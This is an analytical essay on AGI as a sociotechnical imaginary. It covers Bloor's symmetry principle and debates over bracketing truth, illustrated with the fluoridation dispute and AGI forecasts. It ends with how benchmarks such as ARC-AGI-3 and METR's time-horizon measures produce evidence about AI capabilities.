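# AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary and the evidence about AI capabilities

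## What it means to call AGI a sociotechnical imaginary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, name it as their goal. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and come to accept scientific knowledge and technologies, have begun to analyse AGI as a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that technology will bring about and that already organises money, authority and policy. They study the belief in AGI and the institutions that promote it. Whether AGI is coming is a separate question, and it is debatable whether studying the belief can help answer it.

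In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI could arrive within two to three years. "It's soon," he said, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had still said it could take five to ten years. An analyst could ask two different questions about the new forecast. One is whom it addresses, what it helps the company obtain and which policies it makes look urgent. Hassabis has given some evidence on this by acknowledging that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The other question is whether the forecast is true. Answering that involves looking at test results and at the gaps Hassabis listed earlier in the year, including memory and the ability to keep learning from experience.

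It is not obvious that the first analyst's findings should change the 2028 estimate of a reader who has to draft a law or choose a career. The speaker's admission that he wants to rouse governments would make sense whether he is exaggerating or speaking urgently because he thinks the date is right.

### The definition, part by part

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear policy in two countries. Jasanoff reworked it for *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a volume that she and Kim edited. The later wording is the one to use, and *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles on the concept, quotes it in full. Under this definition, imaginaries are "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions are animated by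 a shared understanding of how people could live together, in a social order that advances in science and technology make attainable and that supports those advances in turn.

A sociotechnical imaginary must be *collectively held*, so a private conviction does not qualify. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and people start working to make it real. A founder who believes in AGI but persuades nobody has only a vision, as does one whose audience agrees but does nothing about it. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner coined "vanguard vision" for the stage in between, when a small elite promotes a future that the wider society has not yet adopted. A vision may never get past that stage. Hendriks and colleagues cite work by Christiansen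 and Carton on negative emissions technologies (methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air) in Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the technologies but the vision failed to catch on more broadly.

*Institutionally stabilised* means that organisations have built the vision into things that outlast any one speaker, such as charters, budgets, regulations and contracts. AGI meets this condition to a fair degree. OpenAI's charter defines the term, and *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (Scientific American) notes that some governments' AI strategies and policies refer to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) discusses contracts under which the parties' rights change once AGI arrives.

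*Publicly performed* covers the speeches, essays, demonstrations and hearings in which people enact the vision before an audience. At Amazon's re:Invent conference, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a "new renaissance" and said that his company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The effect of such claims depends on who makes them, and Barkett (2026) observes in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that an anonymous blogger could make the same claims without that effect.

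*Desirable* means that the vision includes a judgement about how people ought to live, as well as any predictions. Barkett cites the claim in Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now", and reads it as a moral warrant for whoever is building that future. Much of the talk about AGI concerns catastrophe, but a vision that involves danger can still qualify, because the desirable future may be one in which a responsible institution keeps a dangerous technology under control.

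Jasanoff and Kim began with states, and the 2015 volume widened the concept to corporations, social movements and professional societies. The Harvard programme names IBM, Apple, the Gates Foundation and Greenpeace as examples. It is less clear why a company should count, since OpenAI has none of the elections, territory or coercive power that a state can point to. Barkett answers that the concept concerns what a vision does, regardless of where the speaker's authority comes from. A chief executive's essay addressed to humanity can set the terms in which people imagine a future and present one institution as its proper steward, much as a government white paper can, although voters cannot remove the executive.

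I find no fault with that as a justification—

so a sympathetic reader might put it, and the argument from function does hold up. The evidence is thinner. Barkett analyses two essays, Altman's and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and concedes that close reading cannot show how audiences received them. The essays therefore document a performance. To show that a collective holds the vision, one has to look at what other people do, and here a hostile witness is useful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks the belief mistaken, says that society is making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, as R&D World reported in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). That is a critic's round figure, but it describes people acting on the vision. They do not all act on the same one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites a study by Bakiner of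 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which turned up several competing imaginaries of AI.

### Why "imaginary" does not mean "unreal"

A sociotechnical imaginary can concern a technology that already exists, even though "imaginary" in ordinary English describes something that does not. The concept's first case was nuclear power, which Jasanoff and Kim compared in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", which the state imported and then worked into its own scientific and political practices. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

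Reactors produced electricity in both countries, so the existence of an imaginary is not evidence that a technology doesn't work. The physics of fission was also the same in both, so it could not explain why the two states imagined nuclear power so differently. But nuclear power stations were running long before Jasanoff and Kim wrote about them, whereas there is no system that all sides accept as AGI. The nuclear case therefore leaves open whether AGI will become a working technology.

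Some critics do think AGI is unreal, but they tend to use a word other than "imaginary" to say so. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction" on the grounds that it is not technically feasible. Because this is a claim about engineering, it needs to be supported by engineering evidence.

### Expectations and imaginaries

A neighbouring field, the sociology of expectations, studies how promises about future technologies shape present investment, research and policy. In a 2006 article quoted by Hendriks and colleagues, Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". People construct them to attract attention, justify spending and persuade partners to support a particular innovation. Some promises may help bring about the futures they describe.

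An expectation is a specific claim about the future, while an imaginary is a wider picture of a good society. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Meyer's study of "Industry 4.0", a German programme for digital manufacturing. Individual firms promised more efficient processes or new business models, and trade associations helped members justify particular purchases. These expectations accompanied a broader imaginary of Germany's industrial future, competitiveness and progress as a society.

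The same distinction applies to claims about AGI. "AGI by 2028 or 2029" is an expectation. Amodei's essay, in Barkett's summary, describes a larger picture in which medicine defeats most diseases, the human lifespan doubles, and liberal democracy permanently prevails over authoritarianism. In 2030 anyone will be able to check whether the expectation was correct, provided that people agree on what AGI is. The larger picture can't be checked in the same way, partly because it includes a view of what is worth wanting.

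An imaginary can also last longer than the expectations people attach to it. Hassabis has changed his date for AGI several times, and news outlets disagree about the sequence, as the Free Press Journal pointed out in *'It's Soon'* (2026). His programme has not changed: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." A missed date would count against the forecast, but people could remain attached to the vision, and a correct date would not show that the vision was a good one.

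### What counts as AGI

The term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described it to Scientific American as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers people using it pejoratively, to separate colleagues doing meaningful work from everyone else. The term therefore implied a judgement about research from early on, and it has since acquired conflicting definitions.

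OpenAI's charter sets an economic test for AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. In remarks from January 2026, which Marcus (2026) transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis required every human cognitive capability, including the ability to arrive at something like general relativity. He also required physical skill, so software without a capable robot body would fail his standard however well it scored on a written test. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used a looser standard. He declared AGI achieved because an AI agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, though he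 put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, meets a loose definition of AGI based on performance because it was far better than people at some specific tasks. It does not meet the psychometric definition, which requires a score of 100%. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, with ten points in two of the ten areas tested and none in another.

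Aguilera Briones examined the conflict more systematically, asking whether each family of definitions supports the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources.

| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Popular claims of human-level ability | AGI |
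| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that systems replace workers |
| Position on a graded scale | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Not yet |
| Profile of cognitive abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | Not yet |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Not yet |

One author chose and scored these definitions, and nobody else has checked the scoring, so the table is better evidence that the verdicts differ than that each one is right. Some of the underlying results are also out of date. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and 62.7% under the standard conditions that allow a fair comparison between companies. The test requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments.

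People disagreed about whether the new scores showed AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, replied that closed and deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Marcus judged that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Some academics, as well as executives with something to sell, say that AGI is here. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics at the university make this argument.

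In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace conflicts between definitions of AGI to incompatible values, because defining general intelligence requires deciding which abilities matter. Aguilera Briones concludes that more capability evidence cannot settle the dispute by itself. That is right as long as the definition is unsettled. Once people fix a definition, evidence can show how close a system comes to meeting it, and a system that scores 57% on a stated test this year may score 90% later. Conflicting definitions therefore divide the question of AGI's arrival into several questions, some of which can be answered.

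### Three questions to keep apart

STS is well suited to studying why people believe that AGI is coming. The Harvard programme's *Methodological Pointers* list suitable evidence: policy reports, legislative hearings, advertising, films, interviews, observation of people at work, public controversies and comparisons between countries. Researchers often study the belief without considering whether it is true, an approach called bracketing.

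The capability question is what present systems can do, and answering it requires test results and observation of systems in use. The answers go out of date within months and depend on test conditions, as Astra's two scores show. We will not learn whether a model can learn continuously by interviewing an investor, though we may learn why the investor thinks it can.

Any prediction of whether and when AGI will arrive has to specify a definition of AGI, because the definition is unsettled. It also requires more than assessing present systems, because the outcome depends on technical obstacles that nobody has yet met and on how much money, talent and political permission the work continues to attract. These last three are social facts, which STS scholars study.

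Hassabis's interview raises all three questions, and each needs its own evidence. A historian could trace how his forecasts spread through ministries and boardrooms without learning whether DeepMind's models have a memory problem. Measuring that problem would not explain why ministers believed the forecast, and neither study would produce an estimate for 2028.

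## The symmetry principle and what bracketing truth implies

STS scholars who study belief in AGI without asking whether it is true follow a rule that David Bloor formulated at the University of Edinburgh in the 1970s. The university had set up a Science Studies Unit to teach science students about science and society. Its early staff included Bloor, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology; Barry Barnes, a former research chemist; and Steven Shapin, a former biologist. Bloor named their approach the "Strong Programme". In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he says that their scientific training gave the three shared habits of thought, and that they produced a sociology that looked for the causes of beliefs.

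Earlier sociologists had usually accepted scientists' judgement about who was right, and had explained only why other people kept their mistaken beliefs. Bloor thought accepted beliefs needed explaining too.

### Four tenets and a dispute about fluoride

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor proposed four tenets for the sociology of knowledge. *Causality* means looking for the conditions that bring a belief about. *Impartiality* means explaining both true and false beliefs, both rational and irrational ones, and both successes and failures. *Symmetry* means explaining both sides of each pair by the same types of cause. *Reflexivity* means that sociologists' own beliefs are open to the same kind of explanation.

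A historian can be impartial without being symmetrical. If she attributes astronomy to careful observation and astrology to credulity, she has explained both beliefs, but with one type of cause for the belief she shares and another for the belief she rejects.

The long dispute over adding fluoride to public water supplies shows how the tenets work in practice. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) includes Brian Martin's study of it. Supporters said that fluoride reduced tooth decay. Critics said that it might cause skeletal fluorosis (a bone disease), allergic reactions and cancer, and they objected to treating people without their consent. By 1990, social scientists had published dozens of studies of the dispute. In almost all of them, they assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct and asked why anyone opposed it. Some found that opponents tended to be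 older, more conservative and less educated, and others attributed the opposition to irrationality, alienation or confusion.

These researchers looked for causes only on the opponents' side. An impartial analyst would also ask why dentists and health officials supported fluoridation. They had read trials, but they had also trained in a profession that endorsed the measure, and the United States Public Health Service had been promoting it since 1950. Symmetry also requires the analyst to consider the same kinds of causes for both sides. If she explains a farmer's opposition by his schooling and politics, she has to consider the dentist's too. If she credits the dentist with having read the evidence, she has to find out what the opponents, some of whom were scientists, had read.

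Reflexivity means that the sociologists' own views also need explaining. The Public Health Service invited the sociologist Aaron Spector to study the issue, and his work led to a major project whose researchers considered fluoridation "progressive" and "rational". Martin had heard about the dispute for years from a colleague who was a prominent critic of fluoridation, although he regularly drank fluoridated water and continued to do so. These facts help explain what the researchers wrote, but a reader who wants to know whether fluoride prevents decay would still have to consult the dental research.

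### Four kinds of symmetry

STS scholars use the word "symmetry" for at least four different ideas, and a study of AGI would look different under each.

Bloor's symmetry principle requires analysts to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. An analyst who followed it would look for the same types of cause when explaining why the AI executive Demis Hassabis believes AGI is close and why the critic Gary Marcus believes it isn't. She could attribute Hassabis's forecast to commercial interest and Marcus's to the evidence only if she had looked for both influences on both men and found that they differed in this way.

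In the 1980s Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied the symmetry principle to machines. They argued that historians should not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because people often disagree about what working means. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century, which thrilled athletic young men but seemed dangerous to many other people. An analyst taking this approach to AI would ask how people come to accept one measure of success over another. She could ask this about GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

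Michel Callon and Bruno Latour extended symmetry to humans and things, so that the analyst describes both in the same vocabulary. In a study of a French scallop fishery, Callon described scallops, fishermen and marine biologists all as parties that might cooperate or refuse to. A similar account of AGI would include chips and models as participants, alongside investors and engineers. When Briatte asked Bloor how this development had affected the Strong Programme, Bloor answered "adversely". In *For Bloor and Beyond*, Latour (1998) acknowledged his debt to Bloor but said he could not keep the programme intact, because he thought its definition of the social world was impossible.

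Hendriks and colleagues call Jasanoff's co-production a "symmetrical approach", in which a society's shared visions shape its science and technology, and these in turn shape what the society imagines. In *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability*, Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues (2021) contrast this with a line of work in the sociology of futures that treats a vision as an outside force driving change. They treat the vision as part of the project and as something that needs explaining.

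Under co-production, the study of an imaginary should include the results of capability tests. To explain why Hassabis brought his forecast forward between December 2025 and October 2026, an analyst has to consider what AI systems started to do in those ten months. They may have done little that was new, and he may mainly have been trying to rouse governments, but the analyst can't know this without checking what the systems did. Jasanoff and Kim's study of nuclear power would likewise have made little sense without Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were reactor accidents that became political events.

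An analyst who only wants to know what persuaded a minister can record that the minister saw a high test score and was impressed. If she wants to say that the technology shaped the vision, she also has to know how the test worked. Suppose that a company had trained its model on the test's answers. The score would then have resulted from the company's conduct and had little to do with the model's general ability. The analyst has to be able to distinguish this case from one in which the model really was that capable. She therefore needs a view about what present systems can do, though she can leave the forecast for 2028 undecided.

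### Bracketing, relativism and denial

People often confuse bracketing with relativism and denial, which are stronger positions. Someone who *brackets* the claim that AGI will arrive by 2028 may privately think it true, false or too uncertain to call. A *relativist* says that the claim is correct by one group's standards and incorrect by another's, and that no further standard can decide between them. Someone who *denies* the claim says that AGI will not arrive by then. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* contains a denial, since it calls AGI infeasible.

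Conflicting definitions of AGI do not justify relativism, because whether a given system meets a given definition can have the same answer for everyone.

Scott and colleagues describe bracketing as a matter of method. The analysts they call relativists may or may not believe that a scientific truth underlies a dispute, but they set that question aside in their social analysis. A sociologist can therefore bracket the question of fluoride's effects in research and still vote for fluoridation.

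Bloor goes beyond bracketing truth and calls himself a relativist, but his relativism is fairly modest. He told Briatte that relativism means rejecting absolute knowledge. He holds that scientific theories nearly always "get some things right and some things wrong", and that all are open to revision. He dismisses the idea that a claim can be "true for you" but not for someone else.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian took the Strong Programme to claim that there are many "equally valid" ways of knowing the world, and that science is only one of them. Bloor called this a fantasy of his critics. He said he had recommended equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that someone who divides beliefs into true and false can hardly think them equally valid. I think this answers the charge as it applies to the symmetry principle.

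It is less convincing as a defence of everything that Bloor and Barnes wrote. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, quotes a 1982 passage in which they see no sense in calling some standards "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". A critic could reasonably ask what they would say to a community with different standards, other than that its standards are different. An analyst doesn't have to settle this to study AGI, and can adopt the symmetry principle as a working rule even while rejecting Bloor's view of rationality altogether.

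### Does bracketing leave the study silent?

There is a short argument that a study of this kind cannot say whether AGI is coming:

1. The analyst sets aside whether AGI is coming.
2. What the analyst has set aside cannot appear in her conclusion.
3. So her study, taken alone, gives no verdict on whether AGI is coming.

The first premise describes a method, so it is true only of analysts who follow that method. How many authors on AGI do so is a question for later. Bloor's rule prevents an analyst from explaining a belief by saying that people hold it because it is true, but she can still mention what they saw, measured or built. An analyst working with co-production could fill a chapter with test results and still satisfy the premise, as long as she didn't use them to estimate a date.

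The second premise is right about what the analyst is entitled to assert. If she has declined to judge a forecast throughout her study, she can't conclude that it was hype, because she hasn't argued for that. An analyst who calls it hype anyway is relying on a judgement from outside the study and should give the reader the evidence for it.

But the second premise is false as a claim about what other people can learn from her work. If an accountant lists everything a firm owns and owes but refuses to say whether it is insolvent, readers can still work that out from the list. Similarly, a historian might discover that a laboratory's forecast came from its engineers' records of past progress, or that its publicity department picked the date. Even if she doesn't say whether the forecast was right, a reader who already has views about how reliable engineers and publicity departments are might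 change his estimate of how likely it was to be right.

He could do so only by adding his own premise about how a forecast's source relates to its accuracy. The accountant's reader needs only arithmetic, but the historian's reader needs a substantial claim about the world that her study doesn't contain. The conclusion therefore holds, but only because of the words "taken alone". The absence of a verdict in a study is not a negative verdict, so a reader who finishes it more doubtful about AGI than before should ask where the doubt came from.

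### Why "the same types of cause" leaves room for evidence

Some readers go further and infer from the symmetry principle that people's belief in AGI is no guide to whether it is coming. They reason that if the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs, people would have believed in AGI whether or not it was coming. If this inference worked, sociologists would have a reason to discount the forecasts without looking at any test results.

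It doesn't work, because two beliefs can have the same type of cause and differ in whether they depend on the facts. Suppose two investors each watch a robot fold laundry and conclude that it can. One demonstration is genuine, but in the other a hidden operator is moving the arms. The same type of cause explains both beliefs, since each investor trusted a demonstration. But if the first investor's robot had been unable to fold laundry, she wouldn't have believed that it could, whereas the second investor would have believed it regardless of what her robot could do. We have to examine the particular demonstrations to find this difference, because the type of cause is the same in both cases.

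Bloor also never restricted the causes to social ones. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes his first tenet, which allows for "other types of causes apart from social ones". In the interview with Briatte, he rejected the interpretation that, for him, society determines what scientists believe and evidence has no influence, calling it "a completely indefensible reading of the Strong Programme".

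He did think that some of Harry Collins's writing might invite that reading. Collins, a sociologist of science then at the University of Bath, had compared scientific knowledge to the pictures people see in a fire. He wrote that if the world has to come into the explanation at all, it should play no greater part than the fire does. Bloor called this a *methodological* idealism, meaning that Collins leaves the world out of his explanations as a matter of procedure, without claiming that it doesn't exist.

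Even Collins's stricter method doesn't support the bold conclusion. An analyst who leaves the world out of her explanations from the start will find no trace of its influence, whether or not it had any. If she studied the rise of AI companies this way and reported that their employees' expectations owed nothing to what the models could do, that result would come from her method rather than from evidence about the companies.

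### Laudan's objection

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed the "arationality assumption", under which sociologists of knowledge may explain a belief only when its rational merits cannot explain it. If a chemist accepts a theory because the experiments support it, the experiments explain the belief, and we would need a sociologist only if the chemist had accepted the theory against the evidence.

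Laudan later split Bloor's symmetry principle into three theses, about true and false beliefs, rational and irrational beliefs, and successful and unsuccessful beliefs. Feher (1996) examines his attack on the second thesis. For Laudan, a belief is rational if the believer can give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. Irrational beliefs arise without such reasoning, so he concluded that they must have different types of cause from rational ones.

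Bloor replied in 1984, in *The Strengths of the Strong Programme*, that Laudan first used "rational" to describe how a person arrived at a belief, and later in the same argument used it to judge the belief a good one. Feher illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher William Newton-Smith, in which somebody believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. This person had a reason before forming the belief, so the belief is rational by Laudan's definition. If Laudan excludes it because the reason is a bad one, he is assessing how the person thought rather than describing it.

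Bloor's second reply concerned Walter Charleton, a seventeenth-century writer who adopted the new mechanical philosophy of nature. Laudan had suggested that Charleton might have accepted it simply because it was rationally preferable to the alternatives, as Charleton explained over 400 pages. Bloor agreed that this was possible, but argued that a historian would then have to pursue the kind of inquiry Laudan had wanted to rule out. The historian would have to find out what Charleton thought it rational to take into account, and why he judged differently from the people around him and from his younger self.

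Feher adds a difficulty about time. Kepler held that the moon's attraction causes the tides. Galileo rejected this as an irrational, mystical belief and preferred his own theory, which we now think he supported with bad reasons. If rational and irrational beliefs need different types of explanation, then the right explanation of Kepler's belief changed when later scientists changed their minds about the moon. But no later discovery could change what had led Kepler to believe it.

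I think these replies defeat Laudan's argument as he stated it, but they don't fully answer his worry. Freedman accepts Bloor's relativism but still thinks the symmetry principle is a mistake. Bloor and Barnes agree that reasons can cause beliefs, but add that the standards for a good reason come from human society, as the rules of table manners do. Freedman replies that a standard can have a social origin and still make a great difference to what a person believes. She asks whether a commitment to consistency is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. If "the same type" is broad enough to cover all of these, it is almost uninformative. She would replace the symmetry principle with a finer classification of causes.

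Her proposal would help analysts study AGI forecasts. Suppose two researchers both move their forecasts forward by ten years, one because she checked the tests, found them sound and recalculated, and the other because he noticed that everyone at the conference now has shorter forecasts. Both changes are social in a broad sense, since the first researcher learned from a community what a sound test is. But an analyst who treats them as the same type of change loses the difference that matters most to anyone deciding how much weight to give each forecast. The analyst can record that difference without first deciding whether AGI is coming, so she can accept Freedman's criticism and still bracket that question.

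### Whom even-handed study helps

Scott and colleagues raised a practical problem with symmetry. The people in an ongoing controversy read what the sociologist writes, and an even-handed account tends to help the side with less scientific standing.

They began with a study by Collins and Trevor Pinch of the dispute about psychic phenomena. Collins and Pinch said they were neutral on whether the phenomena existed. Parapsychologists praised the paper and used it to support their case, and critics of parapsychology accused Collins and Pinch of selective reporting.

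Pam Scott had a similar experience studying the Australian Animal Health Laboratory. In 1981 farmers learned that the national science agency, CSIRO, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus into the laboratory once it was finished. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export markets for meat and livestock. CSIRO and its allies called opponents of the plan emotional and unscientific. Scott, who had no stake in the outcome and no expertise in veterinary science, set out to describe how each side had arrived at its claims. She reported that political motives and value judgements had influenced the laboratory's supporters too. The opponents circulated her papers and invited her to address farmers' groups, while one supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up".

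In these cases, the established side starts with the authority of science and the other side doesn't, so an analyst who describes both in the same terms seems to take some authority away from the established side only. The outsiders also seem to have more to gain by helping her. When Martin wrote to 51 people involved in the fluoridation dispute, 36 replied, at about the same rate on both sides. But some of the opponents then sent him a stream of articles, names and comments, which no supporter did. One eminent supporter demanded to see anything that mentioned him before anyone else did. Even a researcher who intends to be fair ends up, in this position, knowing one side's case much better than the other's.

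The evidence comes from a handful of controversies, and the researchers were mostly reporting reactions to their own work. They did not look systematically for cases in which symmetrical study helped the establishment. Collins (1991) wrote *Captives and Victims* to criticise them but called their description of the dilemma "almost entirely right", which counts in their favour.

Collins objected to the conclusion that trying to be neutral is therefore pointless. He distinguished how researchers do their work from the effect it has. Sociologists who report that poverty is worse than a government admits will look like subversives to that government, but nobody thinks they should stop trying to count the poor accurately. He saw neutrality as an instruction about method, which researchers can follow while knowing that their results will help one side. A researcher who fears the effects can drop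 the project, as some physicists left nuclear weapons research. Collins admitted that he feared charlatans might use his own work on parapsychology.

In their response, Martin and his colleagues said that method and effect are harder to separate than this, because a researcher's declared stance influences who will talk to her and what they will give her. They thought researchers should study whether a neutral method is possible. This is a fair point about live controversies, but it calls for more care in collecting evidence and doesn't show that such care is useless. A researcher who notices that all her documents came from one side can look for the other side's.

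A symmetrical study of AGI would probably help whichever side its audience found less credible to begin with. In a ministry that takes its forecasts from the large AI companies, an even-handed account would probably help the sceptics. It might help the believers in a university department where people regard talk of AGI as a kind of religion, because it would treat their reasons as seriously as everyone else's. Which side benefits is not evidence about whether AGI is coming.

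### When the claim is about the future

When Martin studied the fluoridation dispute, fluoride was already in the water and researchers could examine its effect on people's teeth, but nobody can yet check whether AGI will arrive by 2028.

This makes the symmetry principle easier to defend in one way. A sociologist of fluoridation might be tempted to explain the supporters' belief by its truth, but a sociologist studying a forecast for 2028 is unlikely to be, since she doesn't know whether the forecast is true. Laudan's rule would also be awkward to apply. Under it, sociologists explain only beliefs that lack rational merit, and well-informed people disagree about which AGI forecasts lack it. As with Kepler and the tides, whatever caused Hassabis to say what he did in October 2026 has already happened, so a historian can start studying those causes now. She may have to correct her account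 later if the systems of 2026 turn out to have been much weaker than their scores suggested, because some of the evidence he relied on would then have been misleading.

The world can also influence the belief only in a different way. Decayed teeth can cause a belief about decayed teeth, but an event in 2028 can't cause a belief in 2026. A barometer falls before a storm because the low pressure that moves the needle also brings the bad weather. A forecast of AGI can depend on the facts only in this indirect way. Something that exists now, such as a steady rate of improvement or an unsolved problem with memory, has to affect both the forecast and what happens later. So when an analyst of AGI follows Bloor and counts experience among the causes of belief, she can only mean experience of present systems and past progress. Showing that the forecaster paid attention to these doesn't establish how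 good a guide they are to 2028, which is a technical question.

Readers are also more likely to misunderstand an analyst's silence about whether claims are true when the subject is AGI. Someone who reads a neutral study of fluoridation can check the dental research to see which side was right, but a reader of a neutral study of AGI can't look up the answer and may infer it from the author's tone. If the author describes the believers' interests at length and their evidence in a sentence, many readers will conclude that there wasn't much evidence, whatever her introduction says about bracketing.

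Unlike a barometer, which has no effect on the storm, expectations of AGI may affect whether anyone builds it, because people spend money and choose careers based on them. Beck and colleagues cite the sociologist Jens Beckert, who writes about "fictional expectations", imagined futures that people help to bring about by acting as though they were likely. An analyst who sets aside whether the forecast is true may therefore still be studying something that influences whether it comes true.

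## How capability tests produce evidence about AI

People learn what AI systems can do, and how much they have improved, largely from tests. Testers choose the tasks, the conditions and what counts as success. Sociologists studied decisions like these in missile tests and physics experiments in the 1980s. Their methods can help readers work out which parts of an AI result depend on the testers' decisions.

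### What a score and a time horizon measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Often the score is the share of tasks that a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software, and a model has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests. A model that scores 70% has passed the tests for 350 problems. That doesn't mean it can do 70% of a programmer's job, because most of that job doesn't come as written problems with tests.

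The score on ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar games, is harder to interpret because it depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed a level as its human baseline. People can solve all the games, but many use more actions than the baseline. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model did worse than an ordinary person.

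METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in units of human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). If an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and b is 1, its 80% horizon is two hours. If b is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only half an hour. Two people can therefore describe the same agent very differently by choosing different success rates.

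A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can keep running, as eWeek noted in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). An agent might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

### The main trends and their limits

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, estimates a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later reported about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its analysis, lowering recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

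Individual time horizon estimates are rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The tests also had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the tasks driving its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and it came to regard values above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities still followed an exponential trend.

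The trend in METR's time horizons can be more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that nobody completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

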